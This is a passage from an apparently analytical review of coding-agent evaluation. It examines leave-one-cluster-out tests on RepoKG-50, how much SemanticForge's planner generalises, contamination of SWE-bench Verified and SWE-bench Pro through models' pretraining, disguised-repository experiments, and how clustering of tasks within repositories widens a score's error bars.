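Freezing an older open model keeps training compute low, since SemanticForge's planner has about a forty-fourth as many weights as Code-Llama-34B. It makes the result repeatable, because anyone can download the same weights years later, whereas a provider may withdraw a hosted model. It also rules out one alternative explanation for a gain, though several others remain.

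But someone deciding whether to install a component needs to know what it adds to the model they use now, and the experiments above show that this can't be inferred from a result for another model. The comparison should also use a good ordinary agent. In *ContextBench* (2026), which measures how well agents retrieve the code they need, mini-SWE-agent searches with simple shell commands and often did better than four scaffolds with more elaborate designs.

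Researchers can isolate a component's effect and check whether it holds across models by freezing each of several models and running it with and without the component. Lewis (2026) did this in *Same Model, Different Harness* with a component that shortens old tool results as a model's context fills up. The component raised the number of SWE-bench Verified tasks one model solved from 43 to 72 out of 169, and it also helped three other models without retuning. These tests limited the context to 20,480 tokens, so the gains may be much smaller with a larger context limit.

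Adding a current model to such a study isn't very expensive. Ge and colleagues estimate that one agent's run through SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500, so a run with the component and one without would cost $700 to $1,000. Repeating both runs would be worth the extra money, because Liu and Han found that, on the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same agent changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as switching scaffolds did.

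SemanticForge could run most of this test with any current model, because its graph and planner only supply context. Its constraint checker is harder to move to another model, because it discards partial answers while the model is still writing them. Hosted models generally don't allow that, so the full system would need a recent model with downloadable weights. Running that model first with the existing planner and then with a retrained one could show whether any lost gain comes from the method or from a planner fitted to Code-Llama-34B.

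## What does leaving out a whole group of repositories show?

RepoKG-50's leave-one-cluster-out test is the benchmark's best evidence about unfamiliar projects, because the query planner was not trained on the test repositories or any others of the same kind.

### The procedure

1. Sort the repositories into groups of similar projects.
2. Set one group aside and train the system on tasks from all the others.
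3. Test the system on tasks from the group set aside.
4. Start again with an untrained system and a different group, until every group has had its turn.
5. Average the scores.

With RepoKG-50's five groups, this means training five planners. A team releasing a planner would normally train a sixth on all the groups. The average score is best read as an estimate of how that sixth planner would do on a new kind of project, not as a description of any one of the five.

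Holding out one repository at a time is less strict than holding out a whole group. If the parcel maintainers also publish a freight package that stores weights in grams, a test that holds out only the parcel package can leave the freight package in the training data. The planner then learns the grams convention without training on the test repository. Holding out the whole group removes both packages if they are in the same group.

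CodeSearchNet, a large collection of functions from open-source projects, was split by project, so one organisation could have projects in both the training and the test data. *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues, 2023) removed from the test data any organisation that also appeared in the training data.

### From superconductors to code

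The name leave-one-cluster-out comes from materials science, where *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?* (Meredig, Antono and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for models that predict the properties of materials. Materials databases contain many variants of a few well-known compounds. Under a random split, nearly every test material has a close variant in the training data, and a model can do well by copying that variant's value. Such a model would be little help in finding a new family of materials.

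Meredig and colleagues grouped the materials with k-means, an algorithm that puts items with similar features together, and repeated the procedure for every number of groups from two to ten. The table gives the median correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 is perfect. The random forest is a standard model that combines many decision trees. The lookup model copies the value of the most similar training material.

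| Property predicted | Random forest, random split | Random forest, group left out | Lookup, random split | Lookup, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting temperature | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Thermoelectric performance | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Fatigue strength of steel | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

For superconductors, the random forest was slightly better than copying under a random split but clearly worse when a group was left out. A trained system should therefore be compared with a simple baseline on the left-out groups too. For SemanticForge's planner, the obvious baseline is keyword search.

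The results also depended on the number of groups. For steel, the random forest's correlation had a standard deviation of 0.37 across the different numbers of groups, which is larger than its median. In artificial data with three tight clusters, the models did worst when k-means divided the data into exactly three groups, probably because a larger number would split a natural cluster and leave some of its members in the training data.

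In *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a description of its platform, Meredig's company still warns that random splits can overestimate performance. Image recognition researchers call holding out a whole group "leave-one-domain-out". *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) illustrates it with a dataset of paintings, cartoons, sketches and photos, where a model trains on three styles and is tested on the fourth.

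An early large-scale test of code models on unfamiliar repositories was the version of Py150 in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on data unlike their training data. Py150 contains 150,000 Python files from 8,421 GitHub repositories, and the model predicts the next token in a file. The original dataset split the files without regard to repository, while the WILDS version reserves 2,471 randomly chosen repositories for testing.

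The model, CodeGPT, correctly predicted 75.4% of class and method names in new files from familiar repositories, and 67.9% in unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy on all tokens fell less, from 74.5% to 69.6%, because keywords and punctuation are similar across repositories.

Py150 holds out individual repositories, so some test repositories may closely resemble ones in training. But because thousands of repositories were assigned at random, the familiar and unfamiliar ones should be about equally difficult, and the 7.5-point loss on names is probably due to unfamiliarity. With only five groups, chosen by type of project, the held-out group may differ in difficulty from the others, so a lower score on it may not be due to unfamiliarity.

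### RepoKG-50's results

Zhang and colleagues report the following Pass@1 scores for SemanticForge.

| Group tested | Group included in training | Group left out | Loss in points | Transfer coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web frameworks | 52.8% | 47.1% | 5.7 | 0.89 |
| Data processing | 48.1% | 44.3% | 3.8 | 0.92 |
| Object-oriented libraries | 50.4% | 46.2% | 4.2 | 0.92 |
| Scientific computing | 47.9% | 42.8% | 5.1 | 0.89 |
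| System utilities | 51.7% | 48.9% | 2.8 | 0.95 |
| **Average** | **50.2%** | **45.9%** | **4.3** | **0.91** |

The transfer coefficient is the score with the group left out divided by the score with it included. For web frameworks, it is 47.1 / 52.8 = 0.89. Zhang and colleagues take the average coefficient of 0.91 as a sign of strong generalisation. They suggest that scores fall least for system utilities because other kinds of project also contain procedural code, while web frameworks and scientific packages have more specialised designs.

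To support this explanation, the paper measures how much the groups' knowledge graphs overlap. It reports a correlation of 0.84 between overlap and performance on unfamiliar groups, with a p-value below 0.01. With five left-out scores, that correlation would give a p-value of about 0.07, so either the calculation includes results that the paper doesn't show, or the p-value is wrong.

### How much of the planner's gain carried over?

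The transfer coefficient describes the whole system, not just the trained planner. Code-Llama-34B, the knowledge graph and the constraint checker work the same way whichever groups are in the training set, so they would keep the coefficient high even if the planner had learned nothing that helps with other groups.

In the ablation, SemanticForge still scored 43.6% with keyword search in place of the planner. So if the planner were no better than keyword search on new kinds of project, the coefficient would still be roughly 43.6 / 49.8, or 0.88. The reported 0.91 is much closer to that than to 1, the value expected if the planner's whole gain had carried over.

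The planner added 6.2 points in familiar repositories, and leaving out a group lowered scores by an average of 4.3 points. On these figures, the planner loses about two thirds of its benefit on an unfamiliar kind of project. Zhang and colleagues don't report this fraction, which is estimated here from two of their results. The estimate assumes that the planner adds about the same number of points in every group, which may well be false. If it added 10 points in web frameworks, the 5.7-point loss there would be a little over half of its benefit, but if it added 6.2, the loss would be nearly all of it. Zhang and colleagues could remove the need for this assumption by reporting the keyword-search version's scores by group, which would require no further training.

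A ratio like the transfer coefficient can also improve while a system gets worse. On Py150, WILDS compares ordinary training with methods designed to help models perform well on new groups, including CORAL and IRM. The table gives accuracy on class and method names, and the ratio calculated as for RepoKG-50.

| Training method | Familiar repositories | Unfamiliar repositories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
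| Ordinary | 75.4% | 67.9% | 0.90 |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 65.9% | 0.93 |
| IRM | 67.3% | 64.3% | 0.96 |

IRM had the best ratio but the worst accuracy in unfamiliar repositories, so comparing scores on unfamiliar repositories directly is more useful for choosing a system for a new project. Removing SemanticForge's planner would bring its coefficient close to 1, because nothing trained on the benchmark would remain, but the system's score would probably fall.

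### Which familiar score to compare with

Zhang and colleagues label the higher set of scores "within-cluster", which suggests that each planner was trained on one group. But those five scores and their error margins are identical to those they report elsewhere for the ordinary split. The comparison planner was therefore almost certainly trained on all five groups, including the test repositories.

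The advantage of this comparison is that both scores in a row describe the same kind of project, so unusually hard web framework tasks should lower both. An experiment in *WILDS* on photos of wheat fields illustrates how much differences in difficulty can matter. A model trained on European fields detected wheat heads with 77.1% accuracy in other photos from the same sites, but only 51.2% in photos from Australia and North America, a loss of 25.9 points. A second model, trained with some of the European photos replaced by the same number from the test locations, reached 63.3% on the remaining test photos, compared with 49.6% for the original model. Unfamiliarity therefore accounted for about 13.7 points, roughly half of the loss, and the rest probably came from harder photos.

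RepoKG-50's comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same test tasks. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they tested the planner on all the tasks in a left-out group or only on those in the ordinary test set.

The comparison also changes three things at once, because leaving a group out of training removes the test repositories themselves, other repositories of the same kind, and about a fifth of the planner's training tasks. The 4.3-point loss combines all three effects.

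The smaller training set can matter a great deal when groups differ in size. *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (2022) points out that k-means can produce groups whose sizes differ by orders of magnitude. Leaving out a very large group then mostly measures how well a model learns from very little data. RepoKG-50's groups can't be that uneven with only 50 repositories, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the group sizes. They could have controlled for training set size by training the comparison planner on equally few tasks, as the WILDS team did with the wheat photos.

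An intermediate test that held out individual repositories but left similar ones in training would separate the other two effects. Zhang and colleagues' five-fold cross-validation by repository would be such a test, but they report no score for it. If SemanticForge had scored 46% there, nearly all of the loss would come from unfamiliar repositories, and their type would hardly matter. If it had scored 50%, the planner would work well on a new web framework as long as it had trained on others. The two results would lead to different advice on collecting training data. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) has a more informative design, testing models that make predictions about coding agents' pull requests on a random split, a split by date and a split by repository.

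Zhang and colleagues also tried adding 25 to 50 example tasks from the new group, but their result is ambiguous. They report that these examples recover 89% of "full-adaptation performance", while a planner with no examples keeps 91% of the familiar score. If both percentages are of the familiar score, the examples made SemanticForge slightly worse. If the 89% refers to the lost 4.3 points, the examples raised its score from 45.9% to about 49.7%. In that case, a company could recover most of the lost score with a few dozen tasks from its own code.

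### Tuning on the wrong group

A group isn't fully left out if researchers use it to choose the system's settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) distinguishes three ways to choose them. Researchers can use validation tasks from the training groups, which reveals nothing about the test group but may favour settings that suit only familiar projects. They can also leave out each training group in turn and pick the settings that do best on average. With five groups, this takes ten extra training runs per combination of settings, one for each pair of groups left out. Or they can use validation tasks from the test group itself, which *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) identifies as a possible leak of test information.

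WILDS avoided the problem by reserving separate groups for validation. For the wheat model, it chose settings using photos from Asia and Africa, which were in neither the training nor the test set.

On RepoKG-50, Zhang and colleagues tuned the three weights in the planner's reward on validation data, which in the ordinary split covers all 50 repositories. They don't mention retuning the weights for each left-out group. If they kept the same weights, the score on each left-out group benefited from tuning on that group. The effect is probably small with only three weights, but it could be larger if they also used the left-out group to decide when to stop training.

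### How another grouping changes the answer

Zhang and colleagues group the repositories by architecture but give no rule for deciding where a project belongs. An object-oriented library for scientific computing, for instance, could go in either of two groups.

In a made-up example, two projects are about parcels and two are about banking. Each subject has one website and one simulator. The planner mainly learns a subject's conventions, such as storing weights in grams or money in cents, so it solves 50% of a project's tasks if it has trained on another project about the same subject, and 40% otherwise.

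| Grouping | Left out | Still in training | Score on the projects left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| By architecture | Parcel website, bank website | Parcel simulator, bank simulator | 50% |
| By subject | Parcel website, parcel simulator | Bank website, bank simulator | 40% |

Under either grouping, the score is the same whichever group is left out. The planner seems to transfer perfectly when the repositories are grouped by architecture, but loses ten points when they are grouped by subject. If it had mainly learned how websites are laid out, the parcel website would be easy with the bank website in the training set and hard without it, so the loss would appear when grouping by architecture instead. A leave-one-cluster-out score therefore measures transfer across whatever difference separates the groups.

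Real code shows similar effects. Arakelyan and colleagues grouped JavaScript functions by organisation, by repository and by folder, then fine-tuned the model CodeT5 on 32 examples from either the test group or a random other group. The table shows how many more points CodeT5 scored when the examples came from the test group, on scales from 0 to 100 that measure similarity to a reference answer.

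| Task | Grouped by organisation | Grouped by repository | Grouped by folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Describing code | 11.4 | 11.0 | 13.3 |

Folders made the least difference for writing code and the most for describing it. Some of this variation may come from the test data, because each grouping's test used different functions, which came from only 8 to 15 groups. *CodeS* (2022) separates code by several properties, including task, programmer, date and tokens. Code classification models lost the most accuracy when the tokens differed.

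One remedy is to use several groupings. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) left out groups of materials by chemical element, by row and column of the periodic table, and by crystal structure. Zhang and colleagues could regroup their 50 repositories by subject, by maintainer or by the main libraries they use. Each new set of five groups would require training five more planners, but the planner is a fairly small model.

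### Transfer among five kinds of project

RepoKG-50 has only five groups, but no single one determines its average loss, which would stay between 4.0 and 4.7 points if any one group were dropped. That stability applies only to these five kinds of project, and losses can vary much more widely. Among the wheat photos, they ranged from 1.2 to 31.0 points depending on where and when the photos were taken. In *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* (2022), a model's accuracy also varied much more with left-out clusters than with random splits. The loss on a sixth kind of Python project, such as a game engine or a compiler, could be far more than 5.7 points.

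Comparing SemanticForge with GPT-4 gives a better idea of what SemanticForge retained, because GPT-4 didn't train on any of the benchmark's training tasks and Zhang and colleagues report its score for each group. On the ordinary split, SemanticForge led GPT-4 by 7.6 to 9.6 points, averaging 8.8. When the test group was left out of training, it led by 2.5 to 6.8 points, averaging 4.5. SemanticForge stayed ahead in all five groups and, if the test tasks were the same in both cases, kept about half its average lead.

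The results therefore support the claim that, among these five kinds of well-tested, open-source Python project, the whole system remains useful on a kind its planner hadn't trained on. The evidence that the planner itself transfers is much weaker, since it kept an estimated advantage of only about two points over keyword search.

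## Had the model already seen the held-out repositories?

The left-out groups in RepoKG-50's test were new to SemanticForge's query planner, but probably not to the system's base model, Code-Llama-34B. The benchmark's projects are public and fairly popular, so many were probably in the model's pretraining data.

| | Base model trained on the repository | Base model never saw it |
|---|---|---|
| **Add-on trained on the repository** | Ordinary split of a public benchmark | Company tunes an add-on on its own private code |
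| **Add-on not trained on it** | Most held-out tests | Private project that is new to the whole system |

Code-Llama-34B had the same pretraining whichever groups the planner trained on, so prior exposure to the repositories can't by itself explain the 4.3-point drop on left-out groups. But that exposure could make the drop look too small. If Code-Llama-34B learned in pretraining that the parcel package stores weights in grams, it may set the right limit even when the planner fails to fetch `units.py`. On a private project, it would probably fail the task without that file.

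### Repository, discussion and solution

If a model's pretraining data includes a copy of the parcel package from before the 30 kg fix, the model could learn the package's layout and its use of grams. If the data includes the issue page, the model may also have learned from a maintainer's comment where to put the check. If it includes the fix, the model may be able to reproduce it from memory. These exposures give very different amounts of help, and evidence that a model had one doesn't show that it had the others.

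In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) measured separately how many benchmark repositories and reference patches appear in The Stack v2, a public collection of code that ends in September 2023. The collection contains all 12 repositories of SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of the reference patches. It also contains all nine repositories and 62.4% of the patches from the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in several languages.

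Such collections contain the patches because they usually include a recent copy of each repository. That copy has earlier fixes as ordinary code, unless developers have since removed or rewritten them. The model's training data therefore includes the corrected function, but not necessarily the bug report that led to the correction.

Training on a fix doesn't guarantee success either. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that all ten leading agents failed, even though the patches were probably in the training data. In 16 of them, the agents failed mainly because they looked for the bug in the wrong place.

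### What models can recall

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports signs of contamination in the company's GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and gave roughly the right Django version for it. Part of a solution can therefore also reach a model through release notes, which list the changes in each version.

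OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details that it hadn't supplied. One judge model rated the answers, and another checked the strongest cases for hints that gave away too much. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes, but the published examples differ in what they establish:

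- **GPT-5.2** received part of a task description, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the exact new condition, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. This is good evidence of exposure to the solution.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** named the right file and function in the astronomy package Astropy and quoted a code comment word for word. But the fix deleted that comment and the code below it, and the question had already described the change. The answer shows exposure to the old repository more clearly than exposure to the fix.
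- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task ID and produced details of the description and the patch, including the corrected pattern for valid usernames. The description it recalled also contained that pattern, so exposure to the issue could be enough to explain both.

OpenAI gives no count of affected tasks, so these examples can't show how common such recall is. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate. Experts revealed each issue to a model in stages and checked whether it supplied correct details they hadn't yet revealed. For every model tested, they found clear evidence of exposure in more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the model recalled part of the patch or tests in more than 18%. The larger figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which it might do from general knowledge of the project.

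*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether ten models could name a file that the fix for an issue changed, given only the repository's name and the text of the issue. The averages below are calculated from the scores in the paper's charts.

| Source of the issues | Tasks | OpenAI o3 | Average of ten models | Average when the issue contained no paths or imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
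| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 217 | 59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular repositories | 245 | 55% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

(The paper's summary gives 53% as the highest score on the other repositories, but its chart shows 56% for Claude Opus 4.)

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised both individual tasks and patterns in SWE-bench's 12 repositories. Results on newer issues give little support to the second claim. If the models had learned those 12 repositories especially well, they should score higher on new issues from them than on new issues from other popular projects, but the averages are nearly equal. The higher scores are mostly on older issues, which is consistent with the training data having included those issues or their fixes.

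The older issues could also be easier, because their fixes may involve long-established files, while fixes for newer issues may involve files that didn't exist when the models were trained. The paper compares repository size and issue length for some of its test sets, but not for the newer issues or the seven other projects.

Liang and colleagues also gave models the code just before each block that a fix changed and asked them to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the other seven models did so in 11.7% to 21.4%. Liang and colleagues made no comparison with unfamiliar code, so some of the matches may be short, predictable lines.

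### How much does exposure raise a score?

Recall matters for a benchmark only as far as it changes the results. One way to estimate its effect is to compare results on tasks whose solutions were probably in the training data with results on the rest. To identify such tasks, Wu and colleagues first prompt a model with fragments of a repository and check whether it fills in rare names. They then look for the reference patch in the last copy of the repository from before the model's training-data cutoff. On models with known training data, this method had an AUC of around 0.9.

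They applied it to published SWE-bench Verified results. The table shows results for the top agent, TRAE with Doubao-Seed, grouped by how long the tasks were estimated to take a human.

| Estimated time | Solved, patch found | Solved, patch not found |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 121 of 137 (88%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 132 of 170 (78%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 10 of 17 (59%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
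| Over 4 hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| **All tasks** | **264 of 326 (81.0%)** | **130 of 174 (74.7%)** |

The overall difference is 6.3 points, but the tasks without a detected patch are also longer on average. If the agent had solved these tasks at the same rate as the "patch found" tasks at each difficulty level, it would have solved 78.3% of them. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for about 2.7 points, and the other 3.6 could reflect exposure. Nearly all of those 3.6 points come from the 42 tasks rated at one to four hours.

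Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination matters more for difficult bugs, because all ten leading agents did worse on longer tasks whose patch wasn't detected than on those whose patch was. But the agents all attempted the same tasks, so a few unusual tasks could affect all ten results. Most of the patches predate the models' training cutoffs, so when a patch wasn't detected, it was usually because developers had later removed or rewritten the code. Code that needs rewriting may also be harder to fix.

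The measured effect has also shrunk. Excluding the detected tasks lowered the resolve rate by 42.5% of its original value for a model from 2023, but by only 5.2% for one from 2025. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that newer models generalise better, but it doesn't show that they recall less, because they may solve more tasks with or without recall.

Chen and colleagues give the agent the same bug in a disguised repository, which avoids comparing different tasks. Their system rewords the issue, changes the project's own names, reorders functions within files and rewrites some code near the bug without changing its behaviour. A class called `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator converts the agent's commands back to the original names, so the original tests can still grade the patch.

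| Model | Original repository | Names changed | Full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% |

The full disguise lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest loss was for Gemini, which Chen and colleagues tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of exposure. Agents also had to search more to find the relevant code. DeepSeek-v4-Flash went from 46 actions per task to 100, and most of the extra actions were searching, reading and exploring. Rewording the issue alone didn't change two models' scores and lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's by two points, so the scores didn't depend much on the exact wording.

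Changing names can make a task harder even for someone who has never seen the project, because `QuerySet` describes a set of database queries and `LedgerSuite` doesn't. To check for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and the same number without it. If the disguise had caused the same proportional loss as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15. This supports familiarity as the main cause of that loss, but the difference is only four or five tasks, for one model.

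We also can't tell from these losses whether the models had learned the repositories or the particular fixes, since new names would interfere with recalling either. A model's knowledge of Django is useful to someone who works on Django, and removing it would make the test less realistic, but recalling the fix for an old bug won't help with the next one.

### Tasks from after the training cutoff

If a developer fixes a bug after a model's training cutoff, the model can't have trained on the fix. But it may have trained on earlier versions of the repository, so using a new task from an old project doesn't guarantee that the surrounding code is new to the model.

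Repositories created after the cutoff are a stronger safeguard, although they often contain old code. When Wu and colleagues tested their method on such repositories, it wrongly classified some as present in the training data. Reused code from older projects was involved in 90.3% of these errors. For example, if a new shipping service copies `units.py` from the parcel package, a model trained on that package has already seen part of the service's code.

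Cutoff dates aren't always public, so Wu and colleagues had to assume a cutoff three months before release for some models. Each new model also needs newer tasks, which limits the size of the test set and makes it harder to compare models over time. The new tasks may differ in other ways too. In RepoPeftBench, scores rose on the newest repositories because the answers were shorter.

Comparing scores on old and new tasks directly can be misleading. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of the newer tasks, a difference of 29.5 points. But it still solved 35.6% of SWE-bench Verified under the full disguise, so most of the difference comes from harder tasks, unless the disguise left a lot of familiarity in place.

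### Renamed projects

RepoCraft gives its six projects new names and descriptions to reduce the effect of pretraining. This is a much lighter disguise, because the model writes the whole project and can choose familiar names and designs. A request for a Python library with scikit-learn's functions is easy to recognise under the name "MLKit-Py". When Luo and colleagues explain how their system plans a machine-learning library, their examples include `silhouette_score` and a `BaseEstimator` class, both names from scikit-learn.

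Some of the agents Luo and colleagues tested could also search the web. They report no run with the original names, so the effect of renaming is unknown. Prior exposure has less effect on comparisons between systems that use the same base model, since those systems share whatever the model learned about scikit-learn in training.

A fixed alias also becomes less useful once it is public. *Repo0* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2026) reuses the six projects and prints the same list of real and substitute names, so future models may learn that MLKit-Py is scikit-learn. Generating new names for each run, as in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, avoids this.

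### SWE-bench Pro's three sets

Deng and colleagues tried to limit contamination through licences and private code. SWE-bench Pro has three parts:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open-source projects with copyleft licences | Tasks and scores published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Open-source projects with copyleft licences | Tasks kept private |
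| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Startups' private code | Scores published, tasks kept private |

Copyleft licences such as the GPL generally require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to use the same licence. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, and Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, calls it a legal deterrent. The licence does not technically prevent training, since anyone can still download the code. When OpenAI ran its questioning procedure on SWE-bench Pro, it found some contamination, but much less than in SWE-bench Verified. No model produced a complete reference patch word for word.

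Deng and colleagues keep the selection of held-out tasks private, but the 12 repositories are public, so a base model may have trained on both the code and the fixes. The set is better suited to detecting whether developers have tuned their systems to the public tasks. This has become more pressing because OpenAI reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If scores on the held-out set rose much less, tuning or contamination would be a likely explanation. Deng and colleagues reserved the set for this check and published no scores for it in their paper.

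Only the commercial set uses code that should be absent from pretraining. Scores on it have been lower, but by very different amounts.

| Model and source of the scores | Public | Commercial | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, launch results (2025) | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 at high effort, paper | 41.8% | 15.7% | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, paper | 42.7% | 9.1% | 33.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, leaderboards (October 2026) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

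The two largest gaps probably have little to do with contamination. At launch, Deng and colleagues reported only 23.3% for GPT-5 on the public set. Their project page describes public runs with no cost limit and up to 250 turns, but the paper describes a limit of 50 turns. If the paper's public scores come from the longer runs and its commercial scores from shorter ones, much of the gaps comes from letting the agents work longer on the public tasks.

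The October figures come from Morph, a software vendor that tracks the leaderboards. Muse Spark 1.1 led both leaderboards, but several newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, weren't listed on either. Morph also lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that score comes from a collection of vendors' own results and isn't comparable with the leaderboard scores. In September 2026, Scale released a revised public set with 642 tasks, after OpenAI found many flawed tasks in the original.

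Even with identical limits, a lower score on private code wouldn't measure contamination. The commercial tasks come from different startups and may require larger changes or have less documentation. Models also generally did best in Go and Python on the public set, so if the startups used less of these languages, scores would fall for that reason alone. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of navigating the startups' codebases.

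A 10-point gap could overstate or understate the benefit of familiarity, depending on whether the commercial tasks were harder or easier than the public ones. Disguising the public repositories would give a better comparison because the tasks would stay the same. If Muse Spark 1.1 still scored about 60% on the disguised repositories, familiarity would explain little of its gap.

A company that wants to use an agent on its own private repositories can still learn more from the 51.5% than from the 61.5%, whatever the reason for the difference. But testing a hosted model on private code means sending that code to the model's provider, so the tasks stay private only if the provider doesn't train on them.

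### Overlap audits

Researchers who know what they trained on can check it against their test tasks, as *MindForge* does. The table breaks down the 17 test tasks whose repositories also supplied command-line programs for *MindForge*'s training data.

| Benchmark | Shared repositories | Affected tasks | Solved by base model | Solved by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | dasel, updo, task | 3 | 0 | 0 |
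| SWE-bench Multilingual | nushell, jq | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| **Total** | **5** | **17** | **11** | **12** |

The one additional success was a task from jq, a tool for processing structured data. Training raised the DeepSWE score by 14.16 points, a net gain of 16 tasks out of 113. None of those 16 came from the shared repositories, so the overlap can't explain the improvement.

A simple comparison of repository addresses would have missed jq, because the training data listed it under its former GitHub address. Another benchmark, NL2Repo, doesn't publish repository addresses, so the MindForge team compared package names. Neither check would catch code copied into a project with another name.

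The shared repositories also appeared in a different form during training. The training environments contained a compiled program and its documentation, without the source code, and the task was to rebuild the program from scratch. The test tasks instead require changes to existing code. But a stronger model, GLM-5.2, wrote the training examples, and if it had seen jq's source code in its own pretraining, it may have reproduced parts of that code in the examples.

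The audit also doesn't cover the pretraining of the base model, Qwen3.6-27B. The base model's 11 successes on the 17 shared tasks could partly reflect earlier exposure to nushell and jq, both public projects. Since the trained model started from the same weights, this doesn't undermine the evidence that MindForge's training helped. But "no repository overlap", which the team reports for five of its seven other benchmarks, refers only to the data added in fine-tuning. An outside team can't run the same audit on pretraining data unless the developer publishes the data or at least lists the repositories in it.

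## How precise is a score when many tasks come from few repositories?

SemanticForge's 49.8% comes from 850 test tasks. Another 850 tasks of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score, and an error bar shows how large the difference could easily be. The most common kind is the 95% confidence interval. For a score p on n independent tasks, it is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.498 and n = 850, it is 1.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 49.8% ± 3.4 points. Across many fresh samples of tasks, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true score. The true score is an idealisation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set, and the true score is the model's average over that set.

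### Why tasks from one repository count for less

The formula assumes that results on different tasks are independent, but results on tasks from the same repository are not. A system that never works out that the parcel package stores weights in grams will probably fail every task that involves a weight limit. Clear names and short functions can also make all of a project's tasks easier. Seventeen results from the parcel package therefore contain less information than 17 results from 17 different projects.

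Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tasks per repository and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same repository. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than any other two tasks. If ρ is 1, the system solves either all of a repository's tasks or none of them. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent tasks would be equally informative.

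RepoKG-50's test set has 17 tasks per repository on average. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 16 × 0.1 = 2.6, so the 850 tasks give about as much precision as 327 independent tasks.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 850 | ±3.4 points |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 472 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 327 | ±5.4 points |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 202 | ±6.9 points |

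Zhang and colleagues report no value for ρ, but 0.1 is a moderate guess. For a system that solves half of its tasks, a ρ of 0.1 means that the true solve rates of individual repositories have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so roughly two thirds of them lie between 34% and 66%. Real differences can be at least that large. On SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues found some repositories where every model solved less than 10% of the tasks and others where some models solved more than 50%.

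Studies of coding agents at work report similar or higher correlations. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports repository-level correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 for three measures of agents' behaviour. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found a correlation of 0.27 across 280 repositories in whether projects rejected the changes that agents proposed. Russo's figure is on a scale that gives higher values than ρ for yes-or-no results. If half the changes were rejected, it would correspond to a ρ of about 0.17. Rejection also depends on the maintainers as well as the code.

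Anyone with the individual results can avoid guessing. Miller's formula for the clustered standard error amounts to

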